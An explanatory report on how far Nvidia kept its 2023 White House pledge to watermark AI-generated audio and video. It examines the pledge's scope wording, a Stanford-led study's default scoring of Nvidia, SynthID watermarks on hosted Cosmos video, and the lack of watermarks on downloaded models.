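# Nvidia's 2023 White House commitment on watermarking and provenance, and how far it was kept

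## What Nvidia promised in September 2023

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips AI developers use to train and run their models. It also builds its own AI models, some of which generate images and video. On 12 September 2023 it agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI that President Joe Biden's administration had drawn up for the industry. The fifth commits companies to giving people a way to find out whether audio or visual content came from an AI system.

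Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in July 2023. The White House announced the second round in September, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed alongside Nvidia. The administration called the pledges a bridge to government action, since it was still preparing an executive order and hoped for legislation. Congress had not yet passed any significant AI legislation, and a Cyprus Mail report described the commitments as a stopgap.

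### Watermarks and provenance data

The fifth commitment names two techniques, watermarking and provenance. A watermark is a signal placed in the content itself, such as in a video's pixels, that software can detect but people usually cannot see. Provenance data is attached to a file and records where the file came from and how it was changed.

If a detector finds a watermark, the content very probably passed through the system that adds that watermark. A negative result doesn't show that the content is genuine, because it may come from another company's model or have lost its watermark through heavy editing. Each watermark also needs its own detector, so someone checking a video of unknown origin may have to try several.

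Provenance data can hold a fuller history, including the device or model that made the file and any later edits, and a cryptographic signature makes tampering with that history detectable. But the data is attached to the file, not the picture itself, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it on upload. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but it doesn't prove that the scene in front of the camera was what it appeared to be.

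Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, drew the distinction a little differently when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on the day Nvidia signed. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he describes cameras and audio recorders that sign what they capture, so that anyone can later confirm it is genuine. He called this the "flip side of watermarks", which identify synthetic content, and recommended using the two together. The White House commitment is narrower because it covers both techniques only as ways of marking AI output, not as ways of authenticating real photographs.

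### The four undertakings

The document that Nvidia joined is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, and its fifth commitment packs four undertakings into one paragraph.

The main commitment is to develop robust mechanisms for marking audio and visual content from the company's publicly available systems. A company may use a watermark, provenance data or both. The document doesn't define "robust". It doesn't list the edits a mark must survive, such as compression or cropping, or set a detection rate it must reach. The commitment doesn't cover written text, so it applies to chatbots and other language models only if they also produce audio or visual content.

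The companies also agreed to develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another) for determining whether a piece of content came from their system. The public can't use an invisible watermark without such a tool. The commitment doesn't specify who should have access to it. Its heading is about enabling users to understand what they are looking at, which suggests public access, but a company that kept its detector in-house could still argue that it had developed one.

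The mark should identify the service or model that created the content, but it need not identify the user. A compliant mark on a fraudulent clip could therefore reveal which company's model made it without revealing who asked for it. That is reasonable on privacy grounds, though it limits the mark's usefulness to investigators.

The fourth undertaking is the loosest. Companies pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing AI content from human-made content. Joining C2PA, the industry coalition that writes a standard for signed provenance data, would be an obvious way to do this, but the document doesn't name any body or set a minimum level of effort.

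### The exemptions

The promise does not cover content that people can readily distinguish from reality, or content that a company designs to be readily recognised as the product of its AI. The document gives the default voice of an AI assistant as an example. A cartoon would presumably be exempt too. Photorealistic video would not be, which matters for Nvidia because its Cosmos models have generated such video since 2025.

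The document also sets no date by which Nvidia had to develop its watermarking system. The duty to mark content applies only to systems a company introduces after it has developed that mechanism, so, read literally, a company that delays the watermark also delays the duty to apply it. That reading is incomplete, because developing the mechanism is itself part of the promise, and the White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments immediately.

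The document also has no separate rule for open weights, meaning model files that anyone may download and run on their own computers. A company can add a watermark to everything a model produces on its own servers, but people who download the model may be able to skip that step. It is unclear from the document whether a company has kept its commitment if it marks only the output of its own service.

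The White House mentioned none of these limits in its plain-language announcement to the press, which said the companies would make sure that users know when content is AI-generated. Anyone who read only the announcement would have expected much more than the companies had agreed to.

### Which models the promise covers

The fifth commitment applies to systems "within scope", and the scope clause is the only thing that changed substantially for the September signatories. The White House's July document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023)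 that the promises would bind only the next generation of models. The think tank CNAS (2023) also singled out the clause in its annotations of the July announcement.

The July threshold was roughly the level of OpenAI's or Google's own best work, but for Nvidia it would have been set by other companies' models, because Nvidia was not among the leading developers. It did offer an image-generation service in 2023, called Picasso, which it had trained with the photo agency Getty Images. Under the July wording, Nvidia could have released a series of better image generators without having to watermark their output, as long as none surpassed the best on the market.

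The September clause instead covers models that surpass the signing company's own "current most advanced model", so Nvidia's next advance would be in scope however it compared with a rival's. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the Stanford-led study by Wang, Huang and colleagues that later scored the signatories, compares the two clauses and notes the change. The difference probably mattered most in the first year or two. If the frontier in the July clause meant the models of July 2023, ordinary progress would soon have taken many mid-ranking models past it.

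The new clause is ambiguous because "current" could refer to the day of signing or to the time of each release. On the first reading, it covers every later Nvidia model better than the company's best in September 2023. On the second, it covers only models that beat all of Nvidia's earlier ones, and not their smaller, cheaper versions. The first reading seems more natural for a promise with a signing date, but the document doesn't rule out the second.

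"Overall more powerful" is even harder to apply. The July text had a separate comparison for image generators, but the September text does not, and there is no agreed way to decide whether a video generator is more powerful overall than a language model from the same company. A strict reading could exclude nearly any video model, though that would be odd for a commitment that is entirely about audio and visual content.

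The September preamble also gained a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI. This helps Nvidia, which mostly supplies chips and software to other developers, because it makes it harder to argue that Nvidia had promised anything about the images and videos that other companies' models produce on its chips. The sentence does not excuse Nvidia from marking the output of its own models.

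### What Nvidia said on signing

Nvidia described the day in a company blog post by Finkle, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*. The post presents the pledges as the same eight the administration released in July and does not mention the new scope clause. Its three examples of the commitments are testing products before deployment, protecting models against cyber and insider threats, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Watermarking is not among them, although the Cyprus Mail mentioned it in the first sentence of its report on the same event.

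The blog post's omission may mean little, since it didn't have to list all eight commitments, but Dally's written testimony to the Senate has the same gap. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) said that everyone who makes, uses or sells AI products is responsible for the products' conduct. He gave two examples of Nvidia's own care. One was NeMo Guardrails, free software that helps developers keep a chatbot's written answers accurate and appropriate, and the other was an internal guidance document on managing the risks of models. He called the White House commitments "a solid start".

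Senator Amy Klobuchar then asked Dally what steps Nvidia had taken, and planned to take, towards responsible development. He listed the guardrails, guidance on the proper use of Nvidia's models, cards describing each model's origin and training data, and tests for bias and safety. He did not mention watermarking, but he offered to supply a full list, so Nvidia may still have had work on it under way. Senator John Kennedy asked whether people should have a right to know that content is AI-generated, and Dally said yes, in most cases. He preferred requiring disclosure of election deepfakes to banning them. Nvidia did not say that day, in the blog post or at the hearing, how or when it would mark the output of its own models.

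### How long the promise lasts

The companies said they intend to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect, and they set no other end date. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to inform the public about it. According to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, acknowledged in July 2023 that the agreements had no defined recourse if a company fell short, but said the government would use every lever it had.

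Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. President Donald Trump's administration revoked its requirements on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The commitments predated the order and did not depend on it, and Wang and colleagues confirm that nobody revoked them.

Two laws address nearly the same subject as the fifth commitment. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, that duty was to start on 2 August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, and applies only to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must include a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free detection tool.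 A 2025 amendment moved the California law's start to 2 August 2026.

Whether either law ends Nvidia's promise is debatable, because the duration clause does not specify whose regulations count. The White House presented the commitments as a bridge to American federal action, which suggests that a European or state law would not replace them, at least outside its own territory. In California, a service with too few users to come under the state law would be covered only by the voluntary promise. A draft federal bill on Senator Marsha Blackburn's website has sections on content provenance requirements and their enforcement, but a draft has no legal force.

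On 29 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the leaders of five other companies signed another voluntary document at the White House, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it consists of four layers of control over advanced models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. In that account, none of the four concerns labelling or watermarking content. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and its text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. It creates no regulatory requirement, so it does not meet the condition for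 ending the 2023 commitments.

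## The record at the end of 2024 and the Stanford-led score

By the end of 2024, about fifteen months after signing, Nvidia had several AI systems that could generate images or speech. The Stanford-led study published no assessment of any of them. It treated Nvidia as a company whose main model produces only text, and gave it all four points for the watermarking commitment by default.

### Nvidia's generators before Cosmos

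Nvidia was already working on Picasso, the image service it trained with Getty Images, when it signed the commitment. The two companies had announced their partnership in March 2023. At the Senate hearing in September, Klobuchar asked Dally about the partnership, and he said it let the people who provided the original content earn money from it. Finkle quotes the exchange but doesn't say whether Picasso's images carried a watermark or provenance data.

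Nvidia sold Picasso to businesses that wanted to build their own image generators, and Getty opened one to its customers later that September. Nvidia supplied the technology but Getty ran the product, which makes it harder to decide who should have marked the images. Nvidia could also argue that Picasso was exempt because Nvidia introduced it before having any marking mechanism.

Nvidia also offered synthetic speech through Riva, a software kit for adding speech recognition and computer-generated voices to products. In November 2024 it demonstrated Fugatto, a model that generates and alters music, voices and other sounds, but did not release it, so the commitment did not yet apply to it. Riva is a harder case, because the exemption for an assistant's default voice doesn't clearly cover a synthetic voice that listeners could mistake for a real person's.

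The clearest candidate is probably Sana, an image generator that Nvidia's researchers released with open weights in late 2024. It could make realistic pictures, but it was a small model, so a strict reading of the scope clause would exclude it.

There is an argument for exempting each of these systems, though the arguments differ and some are better than others. Neither Finkle's post nor the Stanford-led study establishes whether Nvidia marked the output of any of them.

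### The work with DARPA

Wang and colleagues mention one relevant activity, Nvidia's collaboration with DARPA (the US military's research agency) to identify AI-generated images. They do so only to explain why Nvidia earned no point under a different commitment, to share information with the government. To earn that point, a company had to share non-public information about risks, capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards.

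They cite two Nvidia blog posts for that entry. Finkle's post doesn't mention DARPA. In the other, *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, Berry announced that Nvidia had joined a group that the US standards agency, NIST, had set up to develop tools and standards for trustworthy AI.

Nvidia described work of this kind in more detail in another blog post, *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*. The company made a set of highly realistic images with StyleGAN3, an image generator its researchers released in 2021, and gave them to academic teams building detectors. The teams could then check whether their detectors recognised images made with a technique new to them. This is a hard test because a detector trained on older generators may miss images from a new one. Edward Delp of Purdue University,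 who led one of the teams, called it a unique situation for people who detect generated images to work closely with people who generate them.

This was probably part of DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme, which develops software for judging whether media was generated or manipulated for malicious purposes. The programme later added an open competition to build models that detect synthetic images.

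Forensic detection of this sort is useful, but it isn't what Nvidia promised in 2023. It looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident and must be updated as generators improve, whereas the commitment is about marks that a company adds on purpose. The StyleGAN3 work also came about two years before the pledge, so it can't be a response to it. At most, the DARPA collaboration could count towards the pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies, though DARPA is neither. NIST is closer to a standards body, but the consortium's remit is much broader than authenticating images and audio.

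### How the study scored companies

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford published the study in August 2025. It later appeared in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on each. A company normally earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. A zero might mean that the company did nothing, that it acted without publishing anything, or that what it published was too vague to count.

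The researchers first read each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports and safety policies. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might satisfy each indicator, and reviewed the pages it linked to. They accepted only what companies had deliberately disclosed about themselves, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because every company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The drawback is that a good score reflects a company's own account of its watermark rather than a test of whether the watermark survives compression or cropping.

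Two of the authors scored every pair independently, each recording a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and all the authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call 75.6% substantial agreement, but it is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Companies earned about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to uncertainty about how they apply to each company.

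The study came out in August 2025 but used only evidence dated 31 December 2024 or earlier. Nvidia launched Cosmos in January 2025, so the score could not reflect the watermark Nvidia applied to Cosmos video that year.

### What Nvidia scored

Nvidia earned 15 of 30 points, or 50%, which tied it with Salesforce for eighth place, at the median and below the mean of 53.3%. Watermarking and provenance was the only commitment on which it earned full marks. It earned six of seven points for public reporting and two of three for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), but none for protecting its model weights or for encouraging outsiders to report problems.

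The first two of its four indicators cover marking, one for audio and one for visual content. The third covers detection tools, and the fourth covers work with industry peers and standards bodies on a technical framework.

All four have the same justification, "Nvidia's flagship models do not generate audio or images", so the score defaults to 1. Wang and colleagues cite no source for any of them. They use "flagship" to mean the model they judge to be a company's most prominent or capable, taking into account how the company describes it. For Nvidia they chose Nemotron-4 340B, a large text model from 2024, and they cite its technical report, model cards and licence for Nvidia's score on public reporting.

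Wang and colleagues posted the study on 11 August 2025 and a revised version on 24 September. The revision did not change Nvidia's four watermarking entries. The conference version also gives Nvidia 50% overall.

### The score without the default points

There are two reasonable ways to take the default points out. If the four indicators really didn't apply to Nvidia, they should disappear from both the points earned and the points available:

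(15 − 4) ÷ (30 − 4) = 11 ÷ 26 ≈ 42%

If they did apply, and Nvidia had published nothing that satisfied them, they should stay in the total as zeros:

(15 − 4) ÷ 30 = 11 ÷ 30 ≈ 37%

The second figure is a lower bound. A generous scorer might have counted the DARPA collaboration or the NIST consortium as work on a technical framework, which would bring the total to 12 of 30, or 40%. Neither activity is evidence that Nvidia marked any content or built a tool to detect its own content.

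The study's chart of scores by commitment also shows 42% for Nvidia, but that figure is the equally weighted average of the company's eight commitment scores and still includes the 100% for watermarking.

Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on this commitment, and eight of them had only default points: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The average across all companies was 92%, the highest for any commitment. Wang and colleagues write that many companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously" because they don't develop audio or visual models. They report that the eight companies that do develop such models averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

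Because so many companies had the same four points, removing them from everyone changes Nvidia's percentage much more than its rank. Nvidia stays eighth in the study's overall totals under either method, though it shares that place with Salesforce, Adobe and Stability AI if the default points become zeros. The default therefore matters little when comparing Nvidia with other companies overall, but a great deal when reading the 100% as evidence that Nvidia was watermarking its output.

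### Whether the default was justified

Wang and colleagues have a sensible case for scoring one flagship model per company. The September scope clause refers to each company's own best model, and companies tend to build many of their products on their flagship. Once Wang and colleagues had chosen a text model for Nvidia, their yes-or-no scheme allowed only two scores on an indicator about images, and a zero would have penalised Nvidia for failing to watermark pictures that the model cannot make.

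But the authors concede that models other than the flagships may also be within scope, and their own criterion for the first two indicators is much wider than the flagship rule. It covers content created by "any of their publicly available AI models", so the fact that Nemotron produces only text does not settle whether Nvidia met it. The remark about vacuous scores is also too broad for Nvidia. Its flagship may not have been an image generator, but the company had certainly developed some.

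The larger problem is that the study applied the flagship rule inconsistently. Several other companies also had text models as their flagships, but the authors scored them on their other products.

| Company | Flagship in the study | Points on watermarking and provenance | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (text) | 4 of 4 | Default |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 (text) | 4 of 4 | A watermark for AI speech, visible labels on AI images, and work on detection and standards |
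| Microsoft | Phi-4 (text) | 4 of 4 | A watermark for synthetic voices, provenance data on AI content, and its part in founding C2PA |
| OpenAI | o1 (text) | 4 of 4 | Watermarks on audiovisual content, a detector for DALL-E 3 images, and membership of C2PA |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models (text) | 0 of 4 | No evidence that it had implemented marking or detection |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (images) | 3 of 4 | Signed provenance data on images, but no evidence for audio |

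Apple's flagship was a set of language models, as Nvidia's was, so the flagship rule would have given Apple four points by default. The researchers instead treated Apple as a company with audio and visual models and looked for evidence. They gave it no points because it planned to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so. If they had treated Nvidia the same way, Nvidia would also have needed evidence to earn points.

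Image generation was a more visible part of Apple's consumer products than of Nvidia's business, which is mostly selling chips. That is a fair reason to examine Apple more closely, but not to give Nvidia full marks. The study doesn't cite it as a reason for Nvidia's score.

Stability AI lost a point because the researchers found no evidence that it watermarked audio, although its flagship generates images, not sound. A strict flagship rule would have awarded that point by default. Stability AI scored 75% after building provenance data into its image service, while Nvidia scored 100% without any evidence of marking. Two published score tables also differ on the detection tools indicator for Salesforce, another company with a text flagship. One gives it the default point, and the other gives it a zero because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

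The default is weakest for the fourth indicator, which covers collaboration with standards bodies. A company can help write a standard for labelling images without having an image generator, and Nvidia had plenty to contribute because it supplies chips and software that other companies use to generate images. The commitment may require little here, but whether Nvidia collaborated is a factual question that doesn't depend on the kind of output its flagship produces.

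A "not applicable" category would have solved most of this. The Stanford-led team could have scored the fourth indicator on the evidence and left the first three out of Nvidia's total if it found that nothing Nvidia offered was in scope. It would still have had to decide whether systems such as Picasso, Riva and Sana were in scope. On the narrowest reading of the commitment, none of them was, and Nvidia had no duty to mark anything by the end of 2024. Nvidia would then not have broken its promise to mark content, but that would not show that it had developed the mechanism it had promised.

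## Watermarks on Cosmos video in 2025

Nvidia launched Cosmos on 6 January 2025, six days after the Stanford-led study's cut-off for evidence. Cosmos is a family of world models, some of which take a text description, an image or an earlier clip and generate video of how the scene might unfold. Developers of robots and self-driving cars need huge amounts of video to train their software, and filming it is slow and expensive, especially for rare situations such as an accident on a snowy road. In the launch release, NVIDIA (2025) offered Cosmos as an easy way to produce "photoreal" training data.

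Much of this video will never have a human audience. A carmaker might generate thousands of clips of one icy junction and use them directly to train its software. But the fifth commitment has no exemption for content made for machines, and the output is an ordinary video file that anyone can post online.

Nvidia's safety software pixelates any generated face larger than 20 by 20 pixels, according to the company's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b* page, so Cosmos is a poor tool for impersonating someone. But people could still use it to fake clips that don't require a recognisable face, such as a factory fire or a self-driving car hitting a barrier.

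### The January and March announcements

In the launch release, nearly sixteen months after signing the commitments, Nvidia described its approach to AI as "in line with the White House's voluntary AI commitments". It also announced that Cosmos videos made through its API catalog, where developers can try models on Nvidia's servers, included invisible watermarks.

Nvidia did not name the watermark. Liu, in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available*, a company blog post from the same month, called it an "inbuilt watermarking system" and gave no further detail. Despite the word "inbuilt", it is more likely that Nvidia added the mark on its servers than that the models produced it themselves, because Liu attributed it only to the models in the API catalog. Neither text mentions a tool for detecting it.

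The January watermark was probably not SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of invisible watermarks, because in March Google presented Nvidia's adoption of SynthID as new. It may have been Nvidia's own method or an open-source one. Checking a hosted clip from February 2025 may therefore require a detector that Nvidia has never identified.

On 18 March, at its GTC conference, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it "is collaborating" with Google DeepMind to integrate SynthID. SynthID would watermark output from the Cosmos NIM microservice (Nvidia's packaged software for running a model) on build.nvidia.com, Nvidia's API catalog site. This release did not mention the White House commitments. The Trump administration had taken office since the January launch, which may or may not explain the omission.

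Google (2025) described the same work as finished, writing that Nvidia "has employed" SynthID on Cosmos and calling this the technology's first external deployment. But the two companies' joint press release, Google Cloud's *NVIDIA, Alphabet and Google Collaborate* (2025), states that Nvidia "will be the first external user". Two of the three statements, including one from Nvidia, which ran the service, suggest that the work was still under way that day. Google may just have described the announcement loosely.

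The date SynthID went live on Cosmos is not public. On an undated page for developers, Nvidia says it "has collaborated" with Google DeepMind to watermark videos from the API catalog. The page presents Cosmos Predict-2, a newer generation than the models announced in March, so it was presumably written some months later, and SynthID was likely running by then. Nvidia was more explicit in 2026, specifying that users cannot switch off SynthID in the hosted version of Cosmos 3 Nano.

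### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to watermark images and video frames. The system adds the watermark to a finished picture, so the company using it does not have to change or retrain the model that made the picture. Nvidia could add it to Cosmos as one more step on its servers.

A neural network called an encoder slightly changes the pixel values of the finished image. The changes depend on the picture, which makes it hard to copy a watermark from one image to another. The encoder can also embed a payload, a string of bits that might record which customer or model the image came from.

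A second network, the decoder, checks for that pattern. It takes only the image being checked, without the original or the prompt, and outputs a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector reports a watermark. Reading the payload is a separate task.

Nvidia's commitment requires a mark to identify the service or model that made the content. Detecting SynthID isn't enough to trace a clip to Cosmos, because Google also uses it on its own images and video. Gowal and colleagues explain that when several companies use the same watermarking system, the payload has to distinguish the companies. None of the March announcements specifies what payload Cosmos videos carry.

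Google trains the encoder and decoder for opposite demands: the mark must be easy for software to find and hard for people to see. The paper expresses the aim as finding an encoder f and a decoder g that

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f(x) is its watermarked version, and τ is a random edit such as a crop or a change of brightness. The function ℓ penalises missed watermarks in the first term and false alarms on unmarked images in the second. E is the average over many images and edits. The constraint limits the visual difference between the watermarked image and the original, measured by d, to at most ε.

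A larger ε lets the encoder make stronger changes, which survive more editing but are easier to see. A longer payload makes watermarking harder because the same small changes have to carry more information. Google sets the detection threshold after training. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more watermarks.

### What the tests establish for video

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners and the one Nvidia most likely uses, though Nvidia hasn't said which. They applied 30 kinds of edit, including compression, rotation, noise and overlaid text, to 10,000 photographs. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of watermarks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best rival system found 90.62% and 83.37%. SynthID-O did worst on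 severe combinations of edits, where it found 98.06%.

SynthID can carry a payload of 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. The decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly after edits of random strength, but only 89.46% after the most severe combinations of edits. At that rate, the full payload would nearly always contain errors unless it included redundancy. A heavily edited clip could therefore still test positive for SynthID without revealing which company's model made it.

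The researchers asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked images and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking system. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the eight systems tested.

Even a 0.1% false alarm rate matters when most of what people check is unmarked. If a platform checks a million images and 1,000 of them carry the watermark, the detector would find nearly all of those 1,000. It would also flag about 999 of the 999,000 unmarked images, so about half of its positive results would be wrong. Google can choose a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more watermarks.

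These are strong results for still images, though the company that makes the product reported them. They don't include a detection rate for Cosmos video. Video compression stores many frames as differences from their neighbours, which can damage a faint signal in ways that compressing a single photograph does not. People also trim clips, change their frame rate and film them off a screen.

Results for single images don't translate simply into results for clips, either. An early Cosmos model, Predict1, produces 121 frames from a text prompt. If a detector flagged a clip whenever any one frame tested positive, and errors on different frames were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would become about 11% per clip (1 − 0.999¹²¹ ≈ 0.114). A detector that pooled the evidence from all the frames could do much better than one given a single image. We can't tell from the photograph tests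 where SynthID's video detector falls between these two designs.

Google Cloud promised that SynthID would protect Cosmos output "without compromising video quality", but published no measurements with the claim. The image study used human raters, whereas Cosmos clips are usually used to train other neural networks, which might pick up a faint pattern that recurs across thousands of videos. The announcements contain nothing about whether this affects the robots or cars trained on them.

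A watermark is harder to protect against deliberate removal than against ordinary editing. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

### The same prompt on two computers

NVIDIA's *cosmos-predict1-7b* (2025) page includes a sample prompt for a photorealistic view through the eyes of a human-sized robot as it moves through a chemical plant, past shelves of boxes and supplies. In the summer of 2025, one developer could have sent this prompt to Nvidia's hosted service while another ran it on a downloaded copy of the same model.

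The first developer's prompt goes to Nvidia's servers, which return a five-second clip at 1280 by 704 pixels. The sample request has no setting for watermarks, and the model card doesn't mention them. The evidence that this clip is marked comes from Nvidia's general statements about the API catalog, which are clear enough to make a watermark very likely. By that summer, it could have been either SynthID or the unnamed watermark from January.

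The second developer needs a powerful graphics chip and about six minutes to make a clip in the same format. Nvidia's *Cosmos Guardrail* documentation sets out the safety steps in the software Nvidia supplies with the model: a list of banned keywords, a language model that blocks harmful prompts, a filter for unsafe frames and the face blur. The steps don't include a watermark. *Cosmos-Predict1-7B-Video2World*, the card for a sibling model that starts from an image or video, doesn't mention one either.

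A gap in a model card is weak evidence on its own, since the hosted model's card has the same gap. Better evidence comes from the Cosmos system card, reproduced on the Transfer2.5 page, where Nvidia explains that downloading a model transfers responsibility for safety mechanisms "such as watermarking" to the user. The second clip is therefore almost certainly unmarked unless the developer adds a watermark. Running the right detectors on both files would be a firmer test than reading the documents, but Nvidia has since deprecated the hosted model, as its *cosmos-predict1-7b* page shows.

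The same system card lists identity checks, usage monitoring, rate limits and human review as the extra controls Nvidia has over hosted models. It doesn't list a watermark, though one would naturally belong there. The omission is probably an oversight in the documentation, but it leaves the announcements and the developer page as the only evidence that the hosted 2025 models had a watermark.

Nvidia's reference to a "NIM microservice" can also mislead, because customers can run that software themselves. The March announcement covered only the microservice "featured on build.nvidia.com". NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Cosmos-Predict1 version presents self-hosting as one of the software's main uses. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the Cosmos microservices don't list a watermarking feature, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos Predict2.5-2b* download page makes users responsible for adding guardrails and other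 safety mechanisms. A customer who installed a Cosmos NIM in its own data centre therefore had no assurance that the videos would carry SynthID.

### What Nvidia offered for downloaded models

A watermark that a separate program adds after generation is easy to leave out, because the downloaded weights produce the frames without it. Even if Nvidia included a watermarking step in its own code, a user could delete it or load the weights with different software. Nvidia's *Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B* page, for example, has instructions for running the model with Diffusers, a general-purpose open-source library.

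Training the model itself to produce watermarked video would make the watermark harder to skip. But this method is tied to a particular model, and Nvidia designed Cosmos for developers to retrain on their own footage. That retraining could weaken the watermark.

Google would also have had reason to object if Nvidia had wanted to include SynthID's encoder in the download. Anyone with a copy could produce matching pairs of marked and unmarked images and study the difference. Gowal and colleagues warn that open release makes forged watermarks a greater concern and could help people attack related versions that a company keeps private. There were therefore reasonable technical grounds for keeping SynthID on the hosted service, but they don't explain why Nvidia couldn't have supplied an open-source watermark instead.

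Nvidia left that to its users. At the launch it encouraged developers to "further enhance guardrail and watermarking solutions". In the system card, it recommends open-source watermarking libraries and calls watermarking "crucial" for letting people know that a video might not be authentic. It doesn't recommend a particular library or require anyone to use one.

The Nvidia Open Model License, which covered the 2025 Cosmos models, requires an attribution notice. A company that offers a product built on Cosmos, or trains another AI model on Cosmos videos, must put the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" somewhere such as its website or product documentation. The notice doesn't have to appear on the video, and someone who only posts a clip online doesn't seem to need one.

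The licence also has a clause against bypassing safeguards. Under the January and April 2025 versions, users automatically lost the right to use the model if they disabled or circumvented any "technical limitation, safety guardrail" or "authentication mechanism" in it. NVIDIA (2025) relaxed this on 24 October, allowing users to remove a guardrail if they replaced it with a substantially similar one suited to their purpose.

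None of these versions mentions watermarks. A lawyer could argue that a watermark is a technical limitation or an authentication mechanism, and the licence defines "Model" broadly enough to include accompanying software. But the clause protects only safeguards "contained in the Model". If the download has no watermarking step, the user has nothing to bypass, and the clause does not require them to add one.

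The licence's anti-bypass clause also does not clearly cover someone who strips the watermark from a hosted clip, because the licence treats a video as an output, separate from the model, and Nvidia claims no ownership of outputs. Other terms might still apply, since Nvidia has separate terms of service for hosted trials and the licence incorporates its Trustworthy AI terms. Nvidia encourages watermarking, but the anti-bypass clause alone doesn't require it.

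### Whether Cosmos is in scope

The September 2023 scope clause covers models that surpass Nvidia's own best. Cosmos is surely in scope if it is compared with Nvidia's earlier image and video generators, but this is much less clear if it is compared with all of Nvidia's models. Size is only a crude measure of power, but the first Cosmos models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Nemotron-4 had 340 billion.

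Later in 2025, Nvidia released Predict2.5 and Transfer2.5 in versions with only 2 billion parameters. Nvidia could argue that the clause doesn't cover these versions if they are compared with its best model at the time of each release.

Nvidia did not make either argument in its announcements. It cited the White House commitments in the same part of the launch release as the watermark, which suggests it was content for people to judge Cosmos by those commitments. This makes a narrow reading of the scope clause look like an excuse after the fact, though the citation isn't a legal admission.

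If the commitment covers Cosmos, the harder question is whether it covers downloaded copies of the model as well as the hosted service. One view is that marking video from the hosted service is enough, because Nvidia controls that service from the prompt to the finished file and can't supervise what people do on their own computers. The September preamble ties responsibilities to a company's role, so one could also argue that whoever runs a downloaded model takes over the duty to mark its output. Nvidia's system card divides responsibility in much the same way.

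The alternative reading is that every publicly available copy of a model counts. The commitment covers content from "any" of a company's publicly available systems, and a model that anyone may download fits that description. The mark should also identify the "service or model" behind the content, and the word "model" would be unnecessary if the commitment covered only hosted services.

This broader reading seems closer to the text, and it also fits better with how people use Cosmos. Nvidia described the API catalog as a place to "preview" the models, but developers who want to customise them or generate training data in bulk have good reason to download them. On the narrower reading, Nvidia could meet the commitment by watermarking only the trial version's output, even if most Cosmos video had no watermark.

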